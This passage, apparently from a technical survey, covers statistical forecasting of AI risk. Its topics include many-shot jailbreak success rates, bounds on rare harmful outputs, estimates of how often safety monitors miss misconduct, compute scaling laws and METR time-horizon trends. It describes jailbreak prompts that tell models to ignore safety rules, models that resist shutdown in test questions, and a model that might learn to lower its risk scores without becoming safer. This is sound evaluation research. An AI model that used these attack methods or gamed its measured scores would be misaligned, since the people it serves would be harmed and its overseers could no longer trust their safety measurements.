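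Some measured success rates do decline as prompts get longer. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 harmful questions, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and GPT-4o judging the responses. When the prompt opened with an instruction to ignore safety rules, the success rate peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rebounded near the maximum length. With an ordinary instruction to be helpful, the main change was a rise near the maximum length.

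The details of these curves are uncertain. With 50 questions, a success rate of 10% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the published error bars reflect only variation from reordering the examples. But the pattern recurred across several models and kinds of example, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

A power law with a positive exponent can't fall and then rise, but the result doesn't contradict a law stated in NLL. Kim and colleagues measured both quantities on Llama 3.1 8B, and the NLL fell steadily while the success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. This can happen because the NLL covers the whole answer, while success depends heavily on whether the model starts to comply. If longer prompts cut the chance of complying from 10% to 5% but make the rest of the prepared answer more predictable, so that its NLL falls from 300 to 280, then the total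 NLL, including the term for complying, falls from 302.3 to 283.0 even though the attack succeeds half as often.

The rate of a behavior can also rise sharply while the NLL falls only slightly. In Ackerman and Panickssery's test of insults, the untuned model's rate of inappropriate replies rose from 42% at 4 shots to about 96% at 48, while the fitted NLL fell by at most about a tenth.

Kim and colleagues' results do undermine the use of an NLL curve to forecast attack success. Anil and colleagues suggest using their power law to predict the prompt length at which an attack will work, but this requires a stable link between NLL and harmful responses. The link is nearly stable for yes/no questions. For open-ended requests, a researcher would have to measure it at several prompt lengths and show that it is stable.

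The content of the examples also mattered less than one would expect if the models were learning from harmful examples. In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers raised the success rate at least as much as harmful ones, and even meaningless filler text worked. Anil and colleagues had found that examples from a single unrelated topic were ineffective, so the two groups may have measured partly different effects. Kim and colleagues' prompts could exploit a general weakness in long contexts. If so, the number of shots is the wrong variable for the horizontal axis.

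The tests used sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful examples, each filling about 128,000 tokens. The success rate followed the length of the prompt more closely than the number of examples. Examples averaged about 1,000 tokens in the smallest set and about 64 in the largest, so a curve fitted to the number of examples in one set could misplace the final rise in another by up to a factor of 16.

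## Forecasting rare failures and missed detections

Researchers can fit a curve to jailbreak results because the attacks sometimes work. Before a release, however, a developer often runs thousands of test queries without a failure. The developer then has no curve to extrapolate, although observing zero failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate.

### What a clean test shows

If each use fails independently with probability r, a test of n uses has no failures with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

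r ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A model with no failures in 3,000 tests may still fail 0.1% of the time, or 1,000 times in a million uses.

The rule assumes that the test queries are a random sample of those the model will receive. It also bounds only the average failure rate. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every query has a 0.1% chance of failing, or that one query in 1,000 fails every time. A test that draws one response per query can't distinguish these cases.

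Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that checking one response per request can miss many of the requests a model sometimes answers harmfully. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 responses to each request. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the likeliest next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random responses, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For OLMo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%. False flags from the automatic judge probably account for some of the increase.

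### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, p, instead of recording a single pass or fail, so even a test with no failures provides information about risk. Queries with p of one in a thousand and one in a trillion will both usually pass, but the first indicates a greater risk of failures in deployment.

They forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries. The worst-query risk is the largest p among them. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries with p above a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model responds once to each query:

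1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n).

Worst-query risk, the share of queries above a threshold, and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million probability of causing a failure, the worst-query risk is one in a million and no query exceeds the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

### The Gumbel tail

All three measures depend on the largest elicitation probabilities, which Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the test. They first convert each p to an elicitation score,

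ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which is −2.6 when p is one in a million, 0.37 when it is 50% and 4.6 when it is 99%. The score can take any value, so an extrapolated score always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

They then assume that the share of queries scoring above ψ falls exponentially once ψ is large:

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ A − ψ/β.

This assumption comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest of many draws from a distribution with an exponential tail follows a Gumbel distribution, after suitable rescaling, and so do the maxima of many other distributions. Setting the share to 1/n and undoing the conversion gives

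−ln p_n = K n^(−β),

where p_n is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, and K is a constant. This is a power-law relation, with the same form that Hughes and colleagues fitted to attack success, but with the number of queries in place of the number of attempts.

To estimate β, Jones and colleagues rank the test queries by score and fit a least-squares line to the ten highest. In an invented example, this line gives a p of one in a million for the top query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the top query in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold increase in queries divides it by 1.5, and β is 0.18. The forecast p is 1.7% for the top query in 100,000 and 16% for the top query in 10 million.

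The case for a Gumbel tail in particular rests partly on an analogy. Jones and colleagues suggest that searching through more queries resembles training a model with more computation, where the logarithm of prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation. The analogy makes a Gumbel tail plausible, but only comparing the forecasts with observed results can show whether the assumption works.

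### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each query, they calculated the probability that the tested model would reply with one specific harmful sentence. This calculation takes a single pass through the model, requires no judge, and can measure probabilities far too small to find by sampling. They tested four models, dividing the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

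Their baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, which makes −ln p lognormal, whereas Biroli's lognormal describes p itself. For worst-query risk, the average error in the base-10 logarithm was 1.7 for the Gumbel tail and 2.4 for the lognormal. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the lognormal ones 72%. The baseline is weak because ordinary queries largely determine its mean and spread, and therefore its tail.

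The table converts the average logarithmic errors into typical factors. The last two rows come from a separate experiment with 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). In that experiment, p was the probability that the model chose the misaligned answer to a two-choice question, such as one about resisting shutdown.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel tail | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
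| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful keyword | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 19 | 330 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned answer | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned answer | 11 | 12,500 |

The Gumbel tail is clearly the better method here, but its typical error of 47-fold is large. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of these worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, which is a base-10 logarithmic error of at most 1. Since the average logarithmic error was 1.7, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5, a factor of about 3,000.

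Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. However, 100,000 queries supply only one deployment set of that size per topic, so 19 topics and four models give at most 76 separate tests, and the models share the same queries.

As in many-shot tests, the probability of one exact wording is only a proxy for harm. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead estimated p by sampling 100 to 500 responses per query and searching them for a keyword. The worst-query forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst query in the evaluation set would remain the worst. But these probabilities could vary much less, because the smallest nonzero estimate of p from 100 responses is 1%.

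Sampling also inflates the highest estimates, because queries rank highest partly by chance. If 1,000 queries all have a p of exactly 1% and each gets 100 responses, about 18 will have four or more failures. The ten highest estimates will then all be at least 4%, and a line fitted through them will rise towards still higher values, even though the true p of every query is 1%.

Angell and colleagues reduce this noise with importance sampling. They draw responses from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 responses from the original model would usually include no failures.

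In their estimates, p also depends strongly on wording. They had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make the request more effective. For one request to Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, the estimated p was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. An evaluation set with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the tail.

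Angell and colleagues report that estimates from 30% of the paraphrases accurately predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70%. This was an easy test because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first. They also split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request in the second set also appeared in the first, worded differently.

### Three kinds of tail

Extreme-value theory allows three limiting shapes for the largest values. Besides the Gumbel, there is the Fréchet, for power-law tails, and the Weibull, for tails that end at a finite maximum. One formula covers all three. If y is the amount by which a score exceeds some high threshold, then

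P(excess > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a power law, a negative ξ gives a maximum excess of σ/|ξ|, and as ξ approaches zero the formula becomes an exponential.

An elicitation probability p can't exceed 1, so it can't have a power-law tail, and extrapolating one could produce a forecast above 1. Converting p to a score prevents that error but doesn't determine the tail's shape, since the scores can have any of the three tails. If the scores have a maximum, the worst query's p levels off below 1, however many queries arrive. If they have a power-law tail, the worst query's p approaches 1 after far fewer queries than the Gumbel forecast implies.

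The next table extends the invented example with each of the three curve shapes, which all pass through the same values at one query in 100 and one in 1,000.

| Queries | Maximum score (ξ = −0.3) | Gumbel (ξ = 0) | Power law (ξ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| One in 300 | 0.0017% | 0.0011% | 0.0008% |
| One in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| One in 100,000 | 0.11% | 1.7% | 44% |
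| One in 10 million | 0.19% | 16% | over 99.9% |

At one query in 300, the curves differ by a factor of about two, too small a difference to detect with ten noisy points. At one in 10 million, the worst query is forecast to work almost never or almost always, depending on the shape chosen. Jones and colleagues suggest testing the fit of each shape for every forecast, but an evaluation set of 1,000 queries would rarely be enough to tell which shape is right.

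### How little ten points determine

Even if the Gumbel shape is right, ten points give only a rough estimate of the slope. An exponential tail in ψ means that 1/(−ln p) has a power-law distribution with exponent c = 1/β, so results about power-law tails apply directly. Gabaix and Ibragimov (2011), in *Rank-1/2*, prove that when n ranked values determine such a line, the standard error of the exponent is approximately

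c × √(2/n).

For ten points, this is 45% of the exponent, compared with about 32% for maximum likelihood. Both formulas are meant for larger samples, so they are only approximate here.

Regression software greatly understates the standard error of a power-law exponent fitted to ranked data, because the ranked points, like those on a cumulative plot, are not independent. In simulations that used the 50 largest values and a true exponent of 1, Gabaix and Ibragimov found that the reported standard error averaged 0.024, while the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.185. Subtracting one half from each rank moved the average estimate from 0.92 to 1.01, which removed most of the bias but did not reduce the spread.

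The problem is worse when the data are dependent. When each simulated value carried over 80% of the previous one, the estimates averaged 1.37 with a spread of 0.52, but the software reported a spread of 0.034. The corrected formula gave only about half the true spread. Queries that one model writes from one instruction may have a similar problem, because many will be near copies of each other.

In the invented example, if the value at one query in 1,000 stays fixed, changing β by 45% in either direction moves the forecast for one query in 10 million from 16% to 2.3% or 41%. Behaviour frequency is even more sensitive to β. The central forecast is that one query in 2.4 billion has a p above 50%, and the same changes in β move this to one in about 300 trillion or one in 26 million.

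*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) calculates the total error from chance in the method of Jones and colleagues. With 44 evaluation queries, 891 deployment queries and a perfectly straight tail, the typical error is equivalent to misjudging the deployment's size by a factor of 25. No forecast that uses only the ten highest scores, and shifts and rescales when they do, could reduce this factor below about ten.

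They also show that the fitted line is too steep on average, so chance tends to raise the forecast. With a hundredfold extrapolation, the average forecast on a straight tail matches the worst query expected in a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. This probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only 34% of the time. Overestimating risk is safer for the public than underestimating it, but this bias isn't a dependable safety margin because its size depends on the number of points and the length of the extrapolation.

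### Kinds of query that the test lacks

Schwarzer and Niekum found the opposite error on real prompts: the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested (270 million to 32 billion parameters). Their prompts were messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and p was the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

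A forecast would underestimate the worst case if the tail were heavier than the fitted line implies, or if the evaluation set lacked a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum built an artificial test of the second cause, in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised prompts made up 0.32% of the queries. An evaluation set of 44 queries has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment set of 891 almost always contains at least one. When the evaluation set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and they can form a perfectly straight line that is irrelevant to the worst case.

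This difference may explain why the two papers' results differ. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic from the same instruction, so their evaluation and deployment sets contained similar kinds of queries. Real users are more varied, and harmful prompts tend to cluster into types. The WildChat result is therefore the more relevant warning for forecasts about a public release, although it covers one data set and a mild form of harm.

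Better statistics can't solve the problem if common queries contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tune the model until its scores follow the line. In the password test, this reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model reduced it by a factor of 3.2. They acknowledge that a model may learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, and recommend checking it with measurements not used in the training.

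### A monitor's miss rate

A monitor's miss rate is the share of real misconduct it fails to flag. Estimating it is the same problem as estimating the rate of a rare failure, but with less data. The n in the rule of three is the number of real cases of misconduct, and a million ordinary transcripts may include only a handful. If a developer plants 300 known cases and the monitor catches them all, the developer can conclude only that the miss rate is probably below 1%. The labels must also be correct, since a labeling error can create an apparent miss or hide a real one.

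The 300 cases are rarely independent. If they consist of 30 types with ten variants each, and the monitor tends to catch or miss a whole type together, the effective number of cases is

n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where k is the number of variants per type and ρ is the correlation between results within a type. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 cases are worth about 55 and the upper limit rises from 1% to 5.5%. With ρ = 1, they are worth 30 and the limit is about 10%. A test with no misses can't be used to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count types instead of cases. Adding new types also improves the test far more than adding variants of old ones.

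Most monitors give each case a suspicion score and raise an alert above some threshold, so a developer can extrapolate from the lowest scores much as Jones and colleagues do from the highest. Suppose the monitor catches all 300 cases with an alert threshold of 0. A line fitted to the ten lowest scores runs from 3 at the tenth lowest to 1 at the lowest. Extended to the threshold, it gives a miss rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of the limit from the rule of three. But changing the slope by 45% can move that estimate to anywhere from 0.02% to 0.2%. The line also includes no data on types of misconduct absent from the test.

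Even when the miss rate is small, the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of cases, as it does with a judge's false flags. Over 1,000 independent cases, that chance is 18% if the miss rate is 0.02%, 63% if it is 0.1% and 86% if it is 0.2%. Uncertainty in the slope alone therefore leaves open whether a miss is likely or unlikely.

If a single miss is tolerable but continued unnoticed misconduct is dangerous, the relevant quantity is the chance that the monitor misses all N repetitions. This is the average of q^N over types of case, where q is the miss probability for each type. It has the same form as the survival rate under repeated attack, and the average miss rate predicts it just as badly. Suppose a monitor misses 0.5% of cases of the common types and 99% of cases of a rare type that makes up 1% of all misconduct. Its average miss rate is 1.5%. If that rate applied independently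 to every case, ten repetitions would essentially never all go unnoticed, but the true chance is 0.9%, almost entirely because of the rare type.

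## Capability forecasts: fitted trends in compute and time

Capability forecasts usually concern models that nobody has trained yet, so a developer can't check them by running a larger test, as they could for a forecast of rare failures in an existing model. Trends in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) are usually power laws, while trends over calendar time are usually exponentials.

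### From compute to calendar time

Suppose that an error measure falls as a power of compute,

y = a C^(−b),

and that developers increase compute at a steady proportional rate g, so that C = C₀ e^(gt) after t years. Substituting gives

y = a C₀^(−b) e^(−bgt),

which is an exponential in time with rate bg. Its slope combines b, which describes the training method, with g, which depends on budgets and the price of chips.

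When growth in compute slows, an ability's trend over time can bend even though its power law in compute stays the same. Suppose an ability rises as the 0.86 power of compute. If compute quadruples every year, the ability doubles every 7 months. If compute growth then slows to a doubling every year, the ability doubles every 14 months, and a forecaster who looked only at dates could not explain the slowdown. But a compute law fitted to one training method leaves out gains from better algorithms, which a time trend includes.

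### How to spend a compute budget

The best-known compute laws predict loss, the average negative log-likelihood per token on text that the model did not see in training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that, for a training compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of training text as C^0.27. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put both exponents near 0.5. With a thousand times more compute, the first rule makes the model about 155 times larger and the second about 32 times larger.

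Later researchers traced much of the conflict to details of measurement, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes. One was that Kaplan and colleagues did not count embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. These make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. Suppose a small model has 26 million embedding parameters and 10 million others, while a large one has 0.3 billion and 10 billion. Between the two models, the total grows 286-fold, while the count without embeddings grows 1,000-fold. If the total grows as C^0.5, the count without embeddings appears to grow as C^0.61. The 2025 paper's own tests supported Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it.

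Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated their rule in three ways. The third was to fit

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is a floor. Training takes roughly 6ND operations. Minimising the loss for a fixed amount of compute gives a best N that grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β).

This third estimate disagreed with the other two. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours in a published chart and repeated the fit.

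| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent a for model size | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Width of the 80% interval for a | 0.001 | about 0.05 |
| Implied tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The original interval for a ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. The refitted value agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, and it implies the ratio they used to train Chinchilla, 20 tokens per parameter.

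The main cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the values small enough for the optimiser to stop before it reached the best fit. It also stopped early on every bootstrap resample, so the estimates hardly moved from their starting values and looked more precise than they were. One of the lead authors confirmed this explanation. Rounding added further error, since printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

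Few papers give enough detail for anyone to find such mistakes. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling trends. Forty-five fitted a power law, and most left out details needed to reproduce the fit.

A high R² does not guarantee that a fitted loss curve will extrapolate well, just as it does not guarantee that a power law describes heavy-tailed data. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival on several collections of training runs. In one comparison, two versions of the rival explained 99.5% and 99.6% of the variance, but the version with the higher R² had nearly four times the other's error on the furthest extrapolations.

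### From loss to tasks

Safety decisions depend on what a model can do, which loss measures only indirectly. Smooth gains in per-token accuracy can look like a sudden jump in task success. For example, if a task requires 50 correct tokens in a row and the chance of getting each token right rises from 90% to 95% and then to 99%, the chance of completing the task rises from 0.5% to 8% and then to 61%.

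Changing the metric removes some of the irregularity but not all of it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results from two earlier projects and found no predictable scaling law for most tasks. Performance rose and fell on some tasks, showed no trend on others, and improved abruptly on still others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that 39% of the tasks scaled reliably. That figure depends on the benchmarks and models in those two projects, so it isn't an estimate of how many dangerous capabilities scale reliably. Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the training text, or the text used to measure loss, could change a task's scaling law.

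Many researchers now predict task performance from loss instead of compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 result that the link between loss and capability holds across changes in model size, architecture and tokenizer, as long as the training data stay the same. This result is useful to a developer forecasting its own next model, but less useful to an outsider comparing companies that train on different data. Loss on text also doesn't measure what a model learns in later training stages such as reinforcement learning.

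Another response is a more flexible curve. Ethan Caballero and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), proposed power laws whose exponent changes smoothly at one or more points. With one break, at x = d, the formula is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f).

The exponent is c₀ well below the break and c₀ + c₁ well above it, and f controls how gradual the change is. The curve can follow many of the shapes that an ordinary power law can't, but it has six constants, and each further break adds three. Fitting it also can't detect a break far beyond the data. With f = 0.5 and c₁ = 1, for example, the break changes y − a by 29% at x = d but by only 0.005% at x = d/100.

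### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely cited time trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it, regardless of how long the model takes.

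METR first pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where that fails, it uses an expert's estimate, which it does for 29% of the 228 tasks in the version it used for most of 2026. It then runs each model about six times per task, with automatic scoring, and fits a logistic curve,

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

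where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. As a research note by METR (2026) explains, the horizon for any other success rate p is

h (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, which implies a β of 0.81. The curve then gives a 27% chance of success on an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

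A two-hour horizon means a predicted success rate of 50% averaged over two-hour tasks, but the rate on individual tasks can be far from 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. The logistic curve describes a mixture of easy and hard tasks, much as the attempts curve describes a mixture of prompts.

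The last step is to plot the horizons against release dates, with only the vertical axis logarithmic, and fit a straight line. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, from a larger set of tasks. The table combines some of these estimates with later figures.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
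| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because long tasks are scarce. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In March 2026, METR also corrected a penalty term in its regression that had affected earlier estimates, including the first four in the table.

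In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements for METR, using much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now have a horizon of about one working week and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

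### Errors in the human times

The time horizons on the vertical axis depend on estimates of how long the tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in these estimates in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the slope stays the same. If the factor grew with task length, the slope would change. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could cause this kind of error.

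Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the logistic curve's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They replaced that assumption with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models, which predicted held-out results better. In their fit, difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. A slight improvement in that range can therefore lengthen a model's time horizon a lot, and extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

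This makes any doubling time that includes models from 2023 and 2024 less reliable, because horizons were crossing the flat stretch in those years. It does not account for the recent growth, however. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, whose horizons are both above 30 minutes, the horizon doubled every 113 days. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, which they call entirely empirical because release dates are not used to estimate the horizons.

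### Which curve through the dates

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. In Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time is 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. In the previous version, which had fewer tasks, different testing software and a partly different set of models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Much of the disagreement about the future is over whether this acceleration will continue, stop or reverse.

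METR defends the plain exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It rejects a logistic curve over time, which levels off, because growth in the horizons shows no sign of slowing and small changes in the early data would give very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason not to trust a fitted ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

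The argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that AI now speeds up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They now expect AI to become better than any human at AI research in 2027. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* instead explains a similar speed-up, to growth of about tenfold a year, by rapidly rising spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that spending is a sizeable share of all compute. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the pace Faisal reports for November 2026, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

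The next table shows how much the choice of curve matters for a threshold of one working month (167 hours). Every curve starts from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025. The last three are invented, and all begin with a doubling time of about 131 days.

| Curve | Horizon in November 2026 | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 131 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| The same, at the ends of its interval | 26 to 57 hours | May 2027 to February 2028 |
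| Doubling every 196 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 92 hours | February 2027 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 46 hours | May 2027 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 200 hours | 32 hours | August 2028 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 100 hours | 28 hours | Never |

Sampling error in the doubling time and in Opus 4.5's horizon each move the forecast date by nine months, in the latter case from April 2027 to January 2028. Depending on the choice of curve, the date ranges from February 2027 to August 2028, or the forecast capability is never reached.

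A working week is about 40 hours, so the November result fits the middle rows of the table better than the doubling times of 196 and 89 days. It can't distinguish between the last three curves, because their predictions of 28 to 46 hours differ by less than the usual uncertainty in a horizon. One of those curves never reaches a horizon of a working month, and another reaches an infinite horizon in June 2029.

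### Forecasts checked against results

Kwa and colleagues forecast in March 2025 that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if their results carried over to real work. Progress was then faster than their seven-month doubling time implied. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour in February 2025, that doubling time predicts eight hours for November 2026, a fifth of the reported value.

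Other forecasters expected longer time horizons than models reached. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that very fast progress might have meant a horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5 had just scored a little over two. The scenario *AI 2027*, published that April, included a faster-than-exponential curve. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), by tdo, noted that this curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. If the ratio between Opus 4.5's two horizons was the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was about an hour. Yet Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote *AI 2027*, calculate that on another measure, the speed-up of research, November 2026 was five months ahead of the scenario.

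*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard it is to revise a forecast on noisy data. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. In February Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours that was compatible with almost any trend. It also solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. The value reported in November, about 40 hours, is at the upper end of her first range and well below her revised forecast. This is only a rough check, because the November value comes from a different task set and the year has a few weeks left.

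### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

Even an accurate forecast of METR's horizon might be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the METR chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam's reconstruction of the METR trend gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes.

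The size of this gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Naam inferred the horizons from each model's score on a separate index of capabilities, rather than using horizons that METR had measured. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete, for instance because the request leaves out necessary information. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the GPT-5 curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under 5. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon.

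METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The November update supports this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

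A constant gap would delay the forecast dates without changing the doubling time. At 131 days per doubling, a 133-fold gap is a delay of about two and a half years. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. But four months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, are weak evidence for a different slope.

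### Attack success and the capability gap

Capability trends are also used in forecasts of safety. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used 22 language models to attack 29 others in more than 600 pairs. They removed the attackers' own safety training, ran four kinds of automated jailbreak on 50 HarmBench requests and allowed up to 25 attempts at each. For each pair, they kept the success rate of the best attack.

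They measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The capability gap δ is the attacker's score minus the target's, after converting both to log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. For each target they fitted

log odds of attack success = kδ + b,

which gives an S-shaped curve in δ. The median line has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, so an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on 31% of requests.

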